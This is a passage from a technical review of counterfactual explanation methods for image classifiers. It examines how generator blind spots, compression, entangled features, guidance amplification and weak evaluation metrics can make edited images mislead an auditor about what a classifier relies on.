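$$\mathrm{range}(G)\subset\mathrm{range}(G_f).$$

$G$ therefore cannot draw anything that $G_f$ cannot draw. This search was more than 99% accurate on the GAN's own images, so a large error on a real photograph probably comes from the generator.

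The reconstructions left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence entirely. The bedroom GAN redrew a dining table with a white tablecloth to resemble a bed with a white sheet. The church GAN neglected people but not fountains, although people are more common in the photographs, so rarity does not fully explain the omissions. If a classifier relied on the people standing in front of a church, the GAN would remove that evidence and still return a realistic picture.

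The study covers GANs up to 2019 and objects on a fixed list, so it would not detect the loss of a faint lesion. A GAN may also be able to draw features that it seldom produces. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) describes a search of a pretrained face generator for unusual faces. Of 19 attributes that fewer than 10% of the training portraits have, 12 were more common in the resulting faces than in the reference images. Others were rarer, and goatees, sideburns and earrings often vanished when a hat appeared. A classifier's gradient might steer a counterfactual search to rare features in the same way, but only if the generator can combine them with the rest of the face.

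### Rare features in diffusion models

Diffusion models also have gaps in what they can draw, although they should be less able than GANs to ignore some training images because they learn by removing noise from all of them. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared 10,000 captioned web images with the images that four text-to-image models drew from the same captions. They used a separate network to split the content of every image into 32,000 learned visual concepts, then calculated a ratio for each concept. The ratio is 0.5 if the concept is equally strong in both sets, below 0.1 if the model suppresses it and above 0.9 if the model exaggerates it.

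Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky all suppressed more concepts than they exaggerated, and concepts that were rare in the real images had the largest errors. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wood textures. The gaps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated strongly with those in version 2.1 (0.82), but much less with those in PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). An auditor who replaced one version of Stable Diffusion with the other would probably still have most of the same gaps.

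Some of these omissions occur because captions do not mention everything in the photograph. Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can find only concepts that the separate network represents, and that 10,000 images may be too few for the rarest concepts.

The figures are worse for classes that are scarce in the training data. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) measures precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that resemble some generated one. On rare classes from two collections of wildlife photographs, it reports a precision of 0.70 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion but a recall of only 0.15 and 0.14. Both collections were known failure cases for Stable Diffusion, so these numbers are not typical, but they show that a model can generate realistic images that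 cover very little of the real data.

Memorisation may be part of the reason. In *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), a standard diffusion model's images of rare classes mostly clustered around the few training examples. If the rare class were a disease, counterfactuals might keep showing it as it appears in the same few patients. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, describe a similar loss of diversity in GANs and note that abnormal cases are scarce in healthcare data.

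Generators also struggle to draw familiar objects with unusual attributes. According to *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which promotes its own remedy, Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws a well-formed rose but leaves out the smiling face specified in the prompt. *RAIGen* (2026) looks for attributes that a diffusion model encodes internally but seldom draws. Such attributes suggest that some omissions arise during sampling and that stronger steering could correct them.

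Nearly all these measurements use images generated from a caption or a class label. A counterfactual method starts from a photograph and keeps much of it, so a feature already in the photograph may survive even if the model would rarely generate it. The model's gaps matter most when the edit has to add a feature, or when added noise has erased one and the model has to regenerate it.

### Detail lost in compression

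Latent diffusion models, which TIME and SCE-LITE-HQ use, also lose detail when their autoencoders compress the image, and the search cannot edit the lost detail. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels (192 numbers) as 4 numbers.

*Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) measures the loss from compressing microscope images of tissue by comparing classification of the originals and the decompressed images.

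| Images | Two types of breast cancer | Nine types of tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.89 | 96.31 |
| After Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 92.89 | 94.36 |
| After the same autoencoder with fine-tuning | 93.96 | 95.73 |

The breast cancer scores varied by about 2.5 points between test runs, so that drop could be chance, but the tissue scores varied by less than half a point. Two points is a small average loss, but for an auditor explaining one decision, the average matters less than whether that image lost its evidence.

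Generators probably lose more detail in images unlike their training data. In *Generative Latent Representations of 3D Brain MRI for Multi-Task Downstream Analysis* (2026), an autoencoder slightly smoothed the boundaries of the cortex and some deep brain structures. With smaller latent codes, reconstructions of scans like those in the training data remained stable, while reconstructions of scans from another dataset deteriorated faster.

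Compression can preserve diagnostic detail. *MedVAE* (2025) trains autoencoders on medical images, and in some tasks classifiers trained on the compressed codes matched or beat classifiers trained on the full images. But these were new classifiers, so the result does not show that an existing classifier would respond to the decompressed image as it did to the original.

Some counterfactual methods compress images much further. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* represents a whole chest X-ray by 100 numbers. The method is partly meant to let doctors check whether a classifier relies on shortcuts, such as changes in the background. A broad background change might survive such compression, but a small mark in a corner, which a classifier might also use as a shortcut, probably would not.

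### Disease added or removed by image translation

Image translation most clearly demonstrates that the make-up of the training data can cause a model to add or remove signs of disease. A translation model redraws an image in another style, for example a brain scan as it would look with a different scanner setting. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) translated between two types of MRI scan, using synthetic scans, half of which contained tumours. They trained three kinds of model with eleven different shares of tumour scans in the target style, from 0% to 100%, for a total of 33 models. They then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in 300 translated test scans.

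CycleGAN, which trains on unpaired images, showed the strongest effect. The more tumours its target data contained, the more of its translations the classifier labelled as having a tumour. This is hard to avoid. If half the source scans have tumours and only 20% of the target scans do, a model that matches the target distribution exactly has to remove the tumour from at least 30% of all the scans. CycleGAN also trains a second network to translate the scans back and penalises any difference from the originals, but the first network can hide in each translated scan the information needed to reconstruct the original.

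The other two kinds of model trained on pairs of matching scans. A conditional GAN gave steadier classifications, but its tumours still grew visibly as the share of tumour scans in the training data rose. A model that minimised pixel error was the most consistent, except that it could not translate tumours when its training data had none. Trained only on tumour scans, it could still translate healthy ones, because every tumour scan also includes healthy tissue. A generator trained mostly on healthy patients may likewise be unable to draw disease, while one trained mostly on diseased patients is less likely to be unable to draw healthy tissue.

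The classifier that checked the translations was only 80% accurate, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but classifier error does not easily explain the trend across the CycleGAN models. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a later review of cancer imaging, reaches a similar conclusion and suggests an extra penalty for errors inside areas that experts marked, such as tumours.

No classifier guided any of these models. A counterfactual generator trained to match a skewed dataset is under the same pressure, and if it removed a tumour for this reason, the result would look like a successful edit from "tumour" to "healthy".

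### The reconstruction check

An auditor can look for lost evidence before making any edit. The program encodes a photograph $x$, decodes it without changes and compares the classifier's scores:

$$\Delta(x)=f\big(G(E(x))\big)-f(x).$$

For a method that adds noise to the photograph, the equivalent reconstruction comes from removing the noise without guidance. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a diseased retina a score of 3 and its reconstruction a score of −1. The decision has flipped before the search begins, but anyone comparing the photograph with the finished counterfactual would attribute the flip to the edit. The generator may have omitted a lesion or introduced an artefact that the classifier responds to, or the encoder may have chosen a poor code.

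Research on causal image models has a formal version of this check. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) calls it composition, meaning that setting an attribute to the value it already has must return the same image. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) repeats this edit several times and measures the distance from the original, both pixel by pixel and with LPIPS.

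Image distance is a poor substitute for the classifier's score. If a lesion covers 100 pixels of a 256 by 256 image and removing it changes each of them by half the brightness range, the average change per pixel is 0.0008 on a 0-to-1 scale. A uniform shift of 0.01, too small to notice, gives an average change about thirteen times larger.

Some methods pass the check without drawing anything. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a useless model that always returns its input gets a perfect composition score. The method in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) calculates an edit from the difference between the model's outputs for the old and new attributes, so the edit is exactly zero when the attributes stay the same. This avoids unwanted changes but is not evidence that the model can draw a given feature. The guarantee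 also covers only the compressed code, so the autoencoder may still lose information. According to *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), the check is ambiguous with classifier-free guidance because it is unclear which attributes to treat as edited when nothing changes.

A more serious limitation is that the check covers only the evidence in the image being explained. A generator that can draw only healthy retinas may reconstruct a healthy retina perfectly. If the auditor asks what would make the classifier label that retina diseased, the search cannot add a lesion and has to change something else. Running the check on real images that the classifier already labels diseased would expose this gap, because their scores would drop after reconstruction.

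Comparing the classifier's scores before and after reconstruction can still miss a feature that the generator cannot draw. Global Counterfactual Directions uses a diffusion autoencoder that encodes an image as a short code and a noise map, which stores fine detail. The method searches only the code. The noise map could therefore carry a lesion into the reconstruction and preserve the score, even though no change to the code would draw that lesion on a healthy retina.

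## Features the generator changes together

A generator may be able to produce every feature that a classifier uses but be unable to change them one at a time, a problem called entanglement. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Some of these changes may come from the noise that diffusion methods add and remove, and others from correlations in the generator's training photographs, where bulbuls might sit on different kinds of branch than jays do.

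Suppose an edit changes only the feathers and the branch, and the classifier's score for "bulbul" rises from −2 to 1. Three invented classifiers could all produce that result:

| Classifier | Score with new feathers only | Score with new branch only | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses feathers | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Uses the branch | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs some of each | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When a counterfactual for a bird classifier changes the feathers and another feature together and the prediction flips, the flip shows only that the two changes together are enough. Finding out whether the classifier relies on one feature or both requires images with only one of the changes, which an entangled generator may be unable to produce. An edit with ten changes has 1,022 partial versions. Most viewers will attribute the flip to the feathers, because that is how a person would tell the birds apart,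 and Sobieski and colleagues warn that unconstrained counterfactuals invite this kind of confirmation bias.

### How guidance strengthens attributes nobody edited

Even when attributes are uncorrelated, a diffusion model can change several of them at once. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* traces this to the way a single guidance weight acts on a model conditioned on several labels, such as "smiling", "male" and "young". To edit a portrait, the program changes one label, keeps the others and redraws the picture. Guidance with weight $\omega$ then samples approximately from

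$$p(x_t)\,p(c\mid x_t)^{\omega},$$

where $c$ contains all the labels and $\omega=1$ means no extra guidance. If the labels are independent given the image, $p(c\mid x_t)$ is a product with one factor per label, and the weight raises every factor to the same power.

For example, suppose the portrait shows a man and the edit should only make him smile. The generator can produce two otherwise equally likely smiling faces, and it assigns the label "male" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Without extra guidance, it draws the more masculine face 60% of the time. With a guidance weight of 3, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^3\approx 3.4$, and it draws that face 77% of the time. The edit therefore tends to make the man look more masculine even though nobody changed that label, an effect known as attribute amplification.

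The remedy is to give groups of labels their own weights. The noise prediction becomes

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+\sum_m \omega_m\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^{(m)})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big),$$

where $c^{(m)}$ keeps the labels of group $m$ and blanks out the rest. One group holds the labels that the edit should affect and the other holds those that should stay the same. In the example, a weight of 3 for the smile and 1.2 for the other labels would bring the share of more masculine faces down to 62%. The model needs no retraining, but the denoising network runs three times per step instead of twice.

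The experiments used 1,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ at 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers measured how well a separate classifier recognised each attribute after the edit, using AUROC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They also reversed each edit and measured the average pixel difference from the original.

| Edit | Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
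| Smiling | None extra | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| Smiling | One weight of 3 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| Smiling | 3 for smiling, 1.2 for the rest | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |
| Young | None extra | 87.5 | 95.7 | 62.3 | 0.115 |
| Young | One weight of 3 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 77.7 | 0.261 |
| Young | 3 for young, 1.2 for the rest | 86.7 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 0.188 |

In edits to the smile, a single guidance weight of 3 made smiling 12.3 points more recognisable, but it also made age 11.7 points more recognisable, which was unwanted. Separate weights kept the gain for smiling and removed the gain for age. They also made edits easier to reverse than the single weight did, though edits were easiest to reverse with no extra guidance.

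Separate weights did not remove the correlations the generator had learned. Changing age made sex 5.7 points less recognisable than without guidance, and changing sex made age 3.9 points less recognisable. Age and sex are the most strongly correlated of the three attributes in the photographs (−0.33). The effect probably arises because younger faces in CelebA-HQ are more often female, so a strong push towards "young" also pushes towards "female". The method assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image, and the paper recommends putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group, where they share one weight again.

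Xia and colleagues had already described attribute amplification in medical images in 2024, in generators given extra training in which a predictor checked the attributes of the edited images. This training probably leads the generator to exaggerate every attribute, because images that show each attribute clearly score better. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, which comes partly from the same researchers, compares such a generator and their 2024 remedy with the two kinds of guidance on chest X-rays. The figures are changes in AUROC, and "other attributes" is an average over the attributes that the edit should not have changed.

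| Method | Sex edit: sex | Sex edit: other attributes | Disease edit: disease | Disease edit: other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a predictor | +7.4 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +5.1 |
| The 2024 remedy | +7.3 | +5.7 | +17.3 | +5.0 |
| One guidance weight of 3 | +7.5 | +10.7 | +17.8 | +5.3 |
| Weights of 3 and 1.2 | +7.6 | +0.6 | +18.8 | +0.6 |

Three of the four methods made patients' sex or race easier to recognise when they were only supposed to add or remove pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The 2024 remedy helped with the sex edit but made almost no difference to the pleural effusion edit.

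The same experiments include a mammogram example similar to the photographer's stamp. Some mammograms show circular markers on the skin. Editing breast density with a single strong weight increased the number of visible circles, and using separate weights prevented this. If a counterfactual method for a density classifier used such a generator, a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier relied on the markers.

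The labels in these experiments came from the datasets, and classifiers only measured the results, so none of the experiments explained a classifier. Their relevance to a counterfactual method depends on how the method uses its generator. DVCE's diffusion model has no labels to amplify. TIME contrasts two prompts that share the same context word, so whatever that word describes should mostly cancel out. A method that contrasts a detailed prompt with an empty one doesn't cancel out the context this way. Separate weights are also possible only for attributes the auditor has labels for.

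### Confining the edit to a region

Sobieski and colleagues control where the edit can happen instead of which attributes it affects. They first choose a region of the image, and every pixel outside it keeps its value, so any change in the classifier's score must come from the pixels inside. This holds for every classifier and requires no labels. For the jay, one edit confined to the head and another confined to the body each changed the prediction to "bulbul".

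The RCSB method uses a generator that is related to diffusion models but starts from an image with a missing part and learns to fill it in.

1. Compute how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's present answer, add up the contributions within small square cells, and select the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image, such as 10%. A user or an object-detection model can supply the region instead.
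2. Mix noise into the region, leaving part of the original content there as a starting point.
3. At each step, estimate the finished image, compute the classifier's gradient on that estimate and use it to steer the filling.
4. Smooth the gradients over successive steps and divide them by the size of the first one, so that no single step dominates.

Sobieski and colleagues tested this on a ResNet50 classifier with about 2,000 ImageNet photographs per pair of classes. On the hardest pair, zebras and sorrel horses, RCSB flipped 94.7% of predictions by changing about a tenth of each image and 99.7% by changing about three tenths. DVCE, which can change the whole image, flipped 57.8%, and the better version of ACE flipped 81.0%. RCSB's images were also closer to real photographs by the Fréchet Inception Distance (8.0 against 33.1 for DVCE), although they acknowledge that keeping most of the original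 pixels may improve such scores.

The most informative result for an auditor comes from regions chosen without the classifier. Sobieski and colleagues used random irregular masks, each covering 10% to 20% of the photograph. RCSB still flipped 87.6% of predictions for zebras and sorrels, and about 97% for each of the other two pairs (cheetahs and cougars, and two cat breeds). When they built regions from pixels ranked in the lowest 30% for contribution to the prediction, the flip rates were still 79.2%, 95.7% and 94.2%, respectively.

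They present these results as evidence of the method's versatility. The results do support that, but they also make a flip in any particular region weaker evidence that the classifier relies on that region. An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on a bird's feathers can draw a mask around the feathers, get a flip and take it as confirmation, when a mask around the feet might have worked as well. The region constraint reduces one source of confirmation bias, but choosing the region introduces another. A fairer test would compare the suspected region with several others of the same size and measure how large a change each one needs to produce a flip. Random masks often cover part of the animal, and in the published examples the edits concentrate there, so these flips are less arbitrary than they may seem.

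Sobieski and colleagues found similar ambiguity in single images. Tiger colouring on either the paws or the snout of a cat was enough to make the classifier label the image "tiger". They also warn that a changed feature may matter only in combination with something else in the image. For example, a red eye might lead to the label "bulbul" only on a bird with a certain body, and an edit confined to the head would not reveal this. A successful edit also does not rule out a shortcut in a part of the image that the method left unchanged.

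Features inside a masked region can still change together. A mask around the mouth separates a smile from a photographer's stamp in the corner, but not from lipstick. This problem is often present in medical images. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion-based editing to stress-test biomedical vision models. A tester might want to know whether a classifier detects a collapsed lung or the drain that doctors insert to treat it. This requires a scan that shows one without the other, but the two will mostly appear together in the hospital scans used to train a generator. If the drain runs across the collapsed lung, no mask around the lung can separate them.

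Some features aren't confined to one region. Age shows in the skin, hair and shape of a face, and a classifier may respond to the brightness of a whole picture. RCSB's generator also gets worse when the region exceeds about 45% of the image. On Bender and colleagues' squares, the classifier relied on the background, which fills most of the picture, so a small region would show only part of it.

Sobieski and colleagues object to general-purpose generators. They point out that Stable Diffusion learned from about five billion images, while an ImageNet classifier learned from about one million. Such a generator could flip the decision by drawing something the classifier never saw in training, and the classifier's response would be poor evidence of how it normally decides. They therefore train the generator on the same data as the classifier. This avoids unfamiliar content, but both models then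 learn the same correlations, which Spanos and colleagues chose a general model to avoid. The better choice depends on which problem is worse for the classifier being explained.

### Masks from the classifier's gradient

RCSB fixes the region to edit before the edit begins, and ACE bases its mask on the pixels that changed most. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives its mask from the classifier's gradient and updates it at every denoising step.

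MaskDiME starts like DiME but estimates the clean image in one calculation, as DVCE does. At each step, it computes how strongly each pixel of that estimate affects the classifier's score for the target class and selects the top 5% of pixels for smiles, or the top 10% for most other edits. It widens this selection slightly to avoid isolated dots and uses the result as a mask. Outside the mask, it restores an equally noisy copy of the original, as ACE does in its second stage, so an area that drops out of the mask returns to the original. A second, smaller mask limits changes to the clean estimate used to compute the gradient. Guo and colleagues added it because, with a single mask, the classifier's gradient weakened as the image approached the target class, and the terms that preserve the original dominated.

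In the paper's comparison on CelebA smiles, the procedure without a mask flipped 100% of predictions but changed an average of 5.71 facial attributes, as measured by an attribute-recognition network. The full method also flipped 100% but changed an average of 2.78. About half of the attribute changes in the unmasked pictures were therefore unnecessary for the flip, although each of those pictures counted as a successful explanation. With a mask that stayed fixed throughout, the average was 2.98 and the flip rate was 99.7%, so most of the improvement came from having a mask rather than from updating it.

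Masking also made the edits vary less with random noise. When Guo and colleagues repeated the edits with different noise, the average perceptual distance between the results was 0.040, less than a fifth of DiME's. MaskDiME was also over 30 times faster than DiME.

The region selected now depends on the classifier, which is an improvement for an auditor, but the gradient is an imperfect guide because it measures sensitivity to small changes in the current picture. When the classifier's confidence is already very high, the gradient may be small at every pixel, and the program will still select the top 5%. After the first step, the current picture also contains content from the generator, so the mask can shift towards an artefact that strongly affects the classifier's score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients may put the mask in the wrong place when there are many classes, as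 on ImageNet. They point out that the edits match the classifier's saliency map, which shows the pixels that affect its score most, but that map also comes from the classifier's gradients, so the agreement is weak confirmation. As with RCSB, features inside the mask can still change together.

### When linked features should change together

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) argue in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* that some features have to change together for a counterfactual to make sense. For example, age may affect the relative size of a patient's organs. A chest scan edited to make the patient look older without resizing the organs would therefore be unrealistic, and a classifier's response to it would not show how age affects its decisions. Dash and colleagues also doubt that the nearest image that changes a classifier's decision should be called a counterfactual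 if the method that produced it ignores such relationships.

ImageCFGen starts from a causal graph, in which arrows connect causes to effects. In a simple graph for portraits, arrows run from "young" to "grey hair" and from both to the image. ImageCFGen estimates from data how strongly each attribute affects the next. For an image $x$ with attributes $a$, it then takes three steps.

1. An encoder $E$ computes a code for everything about the image that the attributes do not describe.
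2. The program sets the chosen attribute to its new value and updates every attribute that depends on it, which gives a new list $a_c$.
3. A GAN generator draws the counterfactual $x_c=G(E(x,a),a_c)$.

Dash and colleagues used these images to audit a classifier that labels CelebA portraits as attractive or not. They found that it was biased with respect to skin and hair colour but not wearing a necklace, and they used the counterfactuals in further training to reduce the bias. They compared each counterfactual with the generator's reconstruction of the photograph instead of the photograph itself, which is sensible because reconstruction errors then affect both images.

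This is the right approach for some audits. A regulator may ask how an applicant's result would differ if the applicant were older. Older people tend to have greyer hair, so a classifier that penalises grey hair disadvantages them even if it ignores every other sign of age. The causal graph also makes the assumed links explicit, so others can dispute them, whereas the links in an ordinary generator are implicit in its weights.

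The effect measured this way still depends on the causal graph as well as on what the classifier responds to. Suppose the classifier's score for "attractive" falls by 2 when hair turns grey and does not change with wrinkles. If the graph has an arrow from age to grey hair, making the person older adds wrinkles and grey hair, and the score falls by 2. Without that arrow, the edit adds only wrinkles, and the score stays the same. The reported effect of age differs for the same classifier and photograph only because the two graphs encode different assumptions about whether ageing turns hair grey.

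The data may not be enough to determine which assumption is right. Dash and colleagues note that two causal models can agree on everything observable, and on the result of every experiment, yet give different counterfactuals for an individual. They assume that the causal graph is known and that its relationships have a simple enough form to estimate from data. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* needs a similar judgement about which labels an edit should affect. It treats the correlation between sex and age in CelebA-HQ as an accident of the dataset. This seems right for photographs of celebrities, but one could not establish it from the images alone.

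An auditor can use a causal generator to study the classifier by ignoring the arrows in its causal graph. ImageCFGen's generator takes a value for every attribute, so the auditor could request an old face with dark hair and a young face with grey hair, then compare the classifier's scores. This works only if the generator can produce such combinations, which may be rare or absent in its training data. Generators can sometimes do this. Dash and colleagues cite an earlier model, CausalGAN, which was trained on CelebA photographs and could generate women with moustaches, a combination not found in those photographs.

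## Automated tests: image scores and planted features

Papers on counterfactual methods usually support their claims with scores computed automatically over hundreds or thousands of edited images. Some scores measure properties of the images, such as how realistic they look or how much they differ from the originals. Researchers can compute these scores for any classifier, but they reveal little about faithfulness. Other tests use a classifier known to rely on a feature that researchers planted in its training data. These do test faithfulness, although a generator trained on the same data can pass them even if its edits don't reflect what the classifier uses.

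### What goes into the usual scores

| Score | What the program compares | A useless method that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The classifier's decision before and after the edit | Return any clear image of the target class |
| FID and sFID | A set of edited images and a set of real ones | Return every photograph unchanged |
| Pixel distance and LPIPS | Each edited image and its original | Return every photograph unchanged |
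| Mean number of attributes changed | An attribute network's labels for the original and the edit | Return every photograph unchanged |
| Non-adversarial rate | The classifier's decision and that of a second network that imitates it | Return any clear image of the target class |

A method that returns the photograph unchanged never flips the decision, and one that returns an unrelated image of the target class produces something far from the original, so reporting several scores together rules out both. It does not rule out a small, realistic edit that flips the decision but shows the viewer the wrong feature, because the scores use only the classifier's decisions and no information about why it made them.

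To compute FID (the Fréchet Inception Distance), a program passes the real and the edited images through Inception, a pretrained classifier, and records the network's internal responses. It summarises each set by the average responses $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the responses vary together:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

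Counterfactuals keep much of the original image, which lowers FID for any method that makes small edits. Split FID (sFID) reduces this advantage by comparing the edits from one half of the photographs with the originals from the other half.

Both versions give better scores to a generator that reproduces the correlations in its training data. In the invented portraits from the discussion of guidance, 40% have a smile and a photographer's stamp, 40% have neither, 10% have only the smile and 10% have only the stamp. Suppose Inception's responses were two numbers, 1 or 0 for the smile and 1 or 0 for the stamp. If a classifier uses only the smile, the ideal edit reverses the smile and leaves the stamp alone. After such edits, 40% of the portraits have only a stamp, 40% have only a smile, 10% have both and 10% have neither. The averages stay the same, but the covariance between smile and stamp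 changes from 0.15 to −0.15, which gives an FID of 0.2. Edits that reverse both the smile and the stamp reproduce the original proportions exactly, so they get a perfect FID of 0, even though they misleadingly change a stamp that the classifier ignores.

Pixel distance and LPIPS would favour the right edit here, because it changes less. They favour the wrong one when the classifier relies on something large. In a 64-by-64-pixel image with an 8-by-8 square, the background has 63 times as many pixels as the square, so changing its brightness by the same amount produces 63 times the total pixel difference. An explanation of a classifier that relies on the background has to make that larger change. How much this matters in practice depends on the method. When Bender and colleagues removed the mechanisms that keep SCE's edits small, the score for altering the background fell from 103.9 to 25.8,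 the opposite of what pixel counts alone would suggest.

The mean number of attributes changed comes from work on CelebA. A network trained to recognise the dataset's 40 attributes, such as "heavy makeup" and "bald", labels the original and edited images, and the metric counts the differences. A stamp is not one of the 40, so adding one does not itself raise the count. The network may also have learned CelebA's correlations, in which case it could report a change in makeup when only a related feature changed.

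Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, deliberately leave out FID, LPIPS and similar scores. They object that FID measures a set of images, not a single explanation. They also argue that distance scores reward edits that spread many faint changes over the picture and tell the user nothing, whereas a readable edit changes one thing clearly.

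The non-adversarial rate addresses a different worry, that a flip depends on quirks of one network's weights. Researchers train a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the classifier from a different random start, and then calculate

$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{\text{edits that flip both the classifier and the surrogate}}{\text{edits that flip the classifier}}.$$

A low value is strong evidence against an explanation, but a high value is weaker evidence for it, because a pattern that fools most networks trained on the same images can fool the surrogate too. The 2026 paper acknowledges this and gives a universal adversarial pattern as an example. The score also does not detect linked features. If the classifier uses only the smile and the generator adds a stamp with it, the smile flips both networks' predictions and the rate is 100%, even though the explanation also shows a stamp that the classifier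 ignores.

The score can also reject a correct explanation. Suppose a classifier uses only the stamp, and the stamp and the smile are perfectly correlated in the training images. The surrogate can then match the classifier's predictions on those images by using only the smile. An edit that changes only the stamp correctly explains the classifier, but it doesn't flip the surrogate's prediction, so the score counts it as adversarial.

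Another problem is that the non-adversarial rate divides by only the images a method flips, so a method that rarely succeeds can still score well. In the 2025 benchmark, ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images in the squares dataset but had a non-adversarial rate of 100%. In 2026 Bender and colleagues added a version that divides by all the images attempted.

### One generator and seven classifiers

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how much such scores depend on the design of the method. They used one diffusion model, trained on ImageNet without labels, to explain seven classifiers, including an untrained network with random weights. For each classifier, they took 50 photographs from each of six classes and edited each photograph towards 11 target classes with four versions of the method, producing 92,400 edited images in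 total.

The method was essentially DVCE, which combines the gradient of the classifier under audit with that of a robust classifier. Besides the flip rate, Väth and colleagues measured how often the other networks in the study assigned the edited image to the target class. The table covers edits towards a closely related class, such as cheetah to leopard. I calculated its lower half from the changes they report.

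| Robust classifier's help | Classifier under audit | Flips to target class | Other networks that see the target class | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Robust ResNet50 | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| Yes | ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Yes | Swin transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Yes | Random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| No | Robust ResNet50 | 84% | 65–76% | 0.38 | 1.88 |
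| No | ConvNeXt | 83% | 1–20% | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| No | Swin transformer | 71% | 1–28% | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| No | Random weights | 0% | 0–4% | 0.22 | 1.54 |

With the robust classifier's help, the edits for the random network had a better FID and a smaller perceptual distance than those for the robust network, although none of them flipped the random network's decision. FID is noisy here because each value comes from groups of 50 images, but the ordering shows that both scores have little to do with how well edits explain a classifier. Even without help, the random network's edits had a perceptual distance of 0.22 from the originals, compared with 0.25 for ConvNeXt's, so most of the measured change would have appeared whatever ConvNeXt had learned.

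Other networks assigned about a fifth of the random network's edits to the target class. Väth and colleagues attribute this to the robust classifier, and the effect almost disappeared when they removed that classifier. For ConvNeXt, removing it cut the share of edits that other networks assigned to the target class from 28–54% to 1–20%, while ConvNeXt's own flip rate fell only from 95% to 83%. This supports the suspicion that the visible content of DVCE's pictures for ordinary classifiers comes largely from the robust classifier. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edit that does not flip the classifier under audit, which would remove all the random network's pictures but keep 95% of ConvNeXt's.

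They read the low agreement between networks differently, as a sign that most classifiers rely on features that do not define the class. This may be true of some classifiers, but an adversarial pattern would produce low agreement too. The agreement score also penalises faithful explanations of faulty classifiers. If a network recognised leopards by a watermark, a faithful edit would add the watermark, and no other network would classify the result as a leopard.

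Two other choices greatly affected the flip rate. Removing the estimate of the clean image, which lets an ordinary classifier guide noisy steps, lowered ConvNeXt's rate from 95% to 37%. Using less closely related target classes lowered it from 95% to 72%, and the Swin transformer's from 90% to 55%. Flip rates from papers that chose their target classes differently are therefore hard to compare.

### Planted features

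In 2025, Bender and colleagues ran the most complete planted-feature benchmark, using three contaminated datasets. In the first, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of CelebA portraits so that it correlated with smiling. The second was the set of squares, in which the background's brightness correlates with the label. The third contained microscope images of tissue, with all the malignant samples from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Tissue from the two hospitals differs in colour, so a classifier can learn the colour and ignore the cancer.

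Two of their scores use the known answer. The dominant rate identifies the feature that usually wins when the planted feature and the real one compete, and divides how often the edits change it by how often the classifier relies on it. A value of 100 means that the two match. The gain measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier, as the share of its errors that disappears after retraining:

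$$\mathrm{Gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}.$$

If the error falls from 20% to 10%, the gain is 50%. The test images for this step no longer contain the artificial correlation.

| Test | Method | Flip rate | Flips that carry over to the surrogate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
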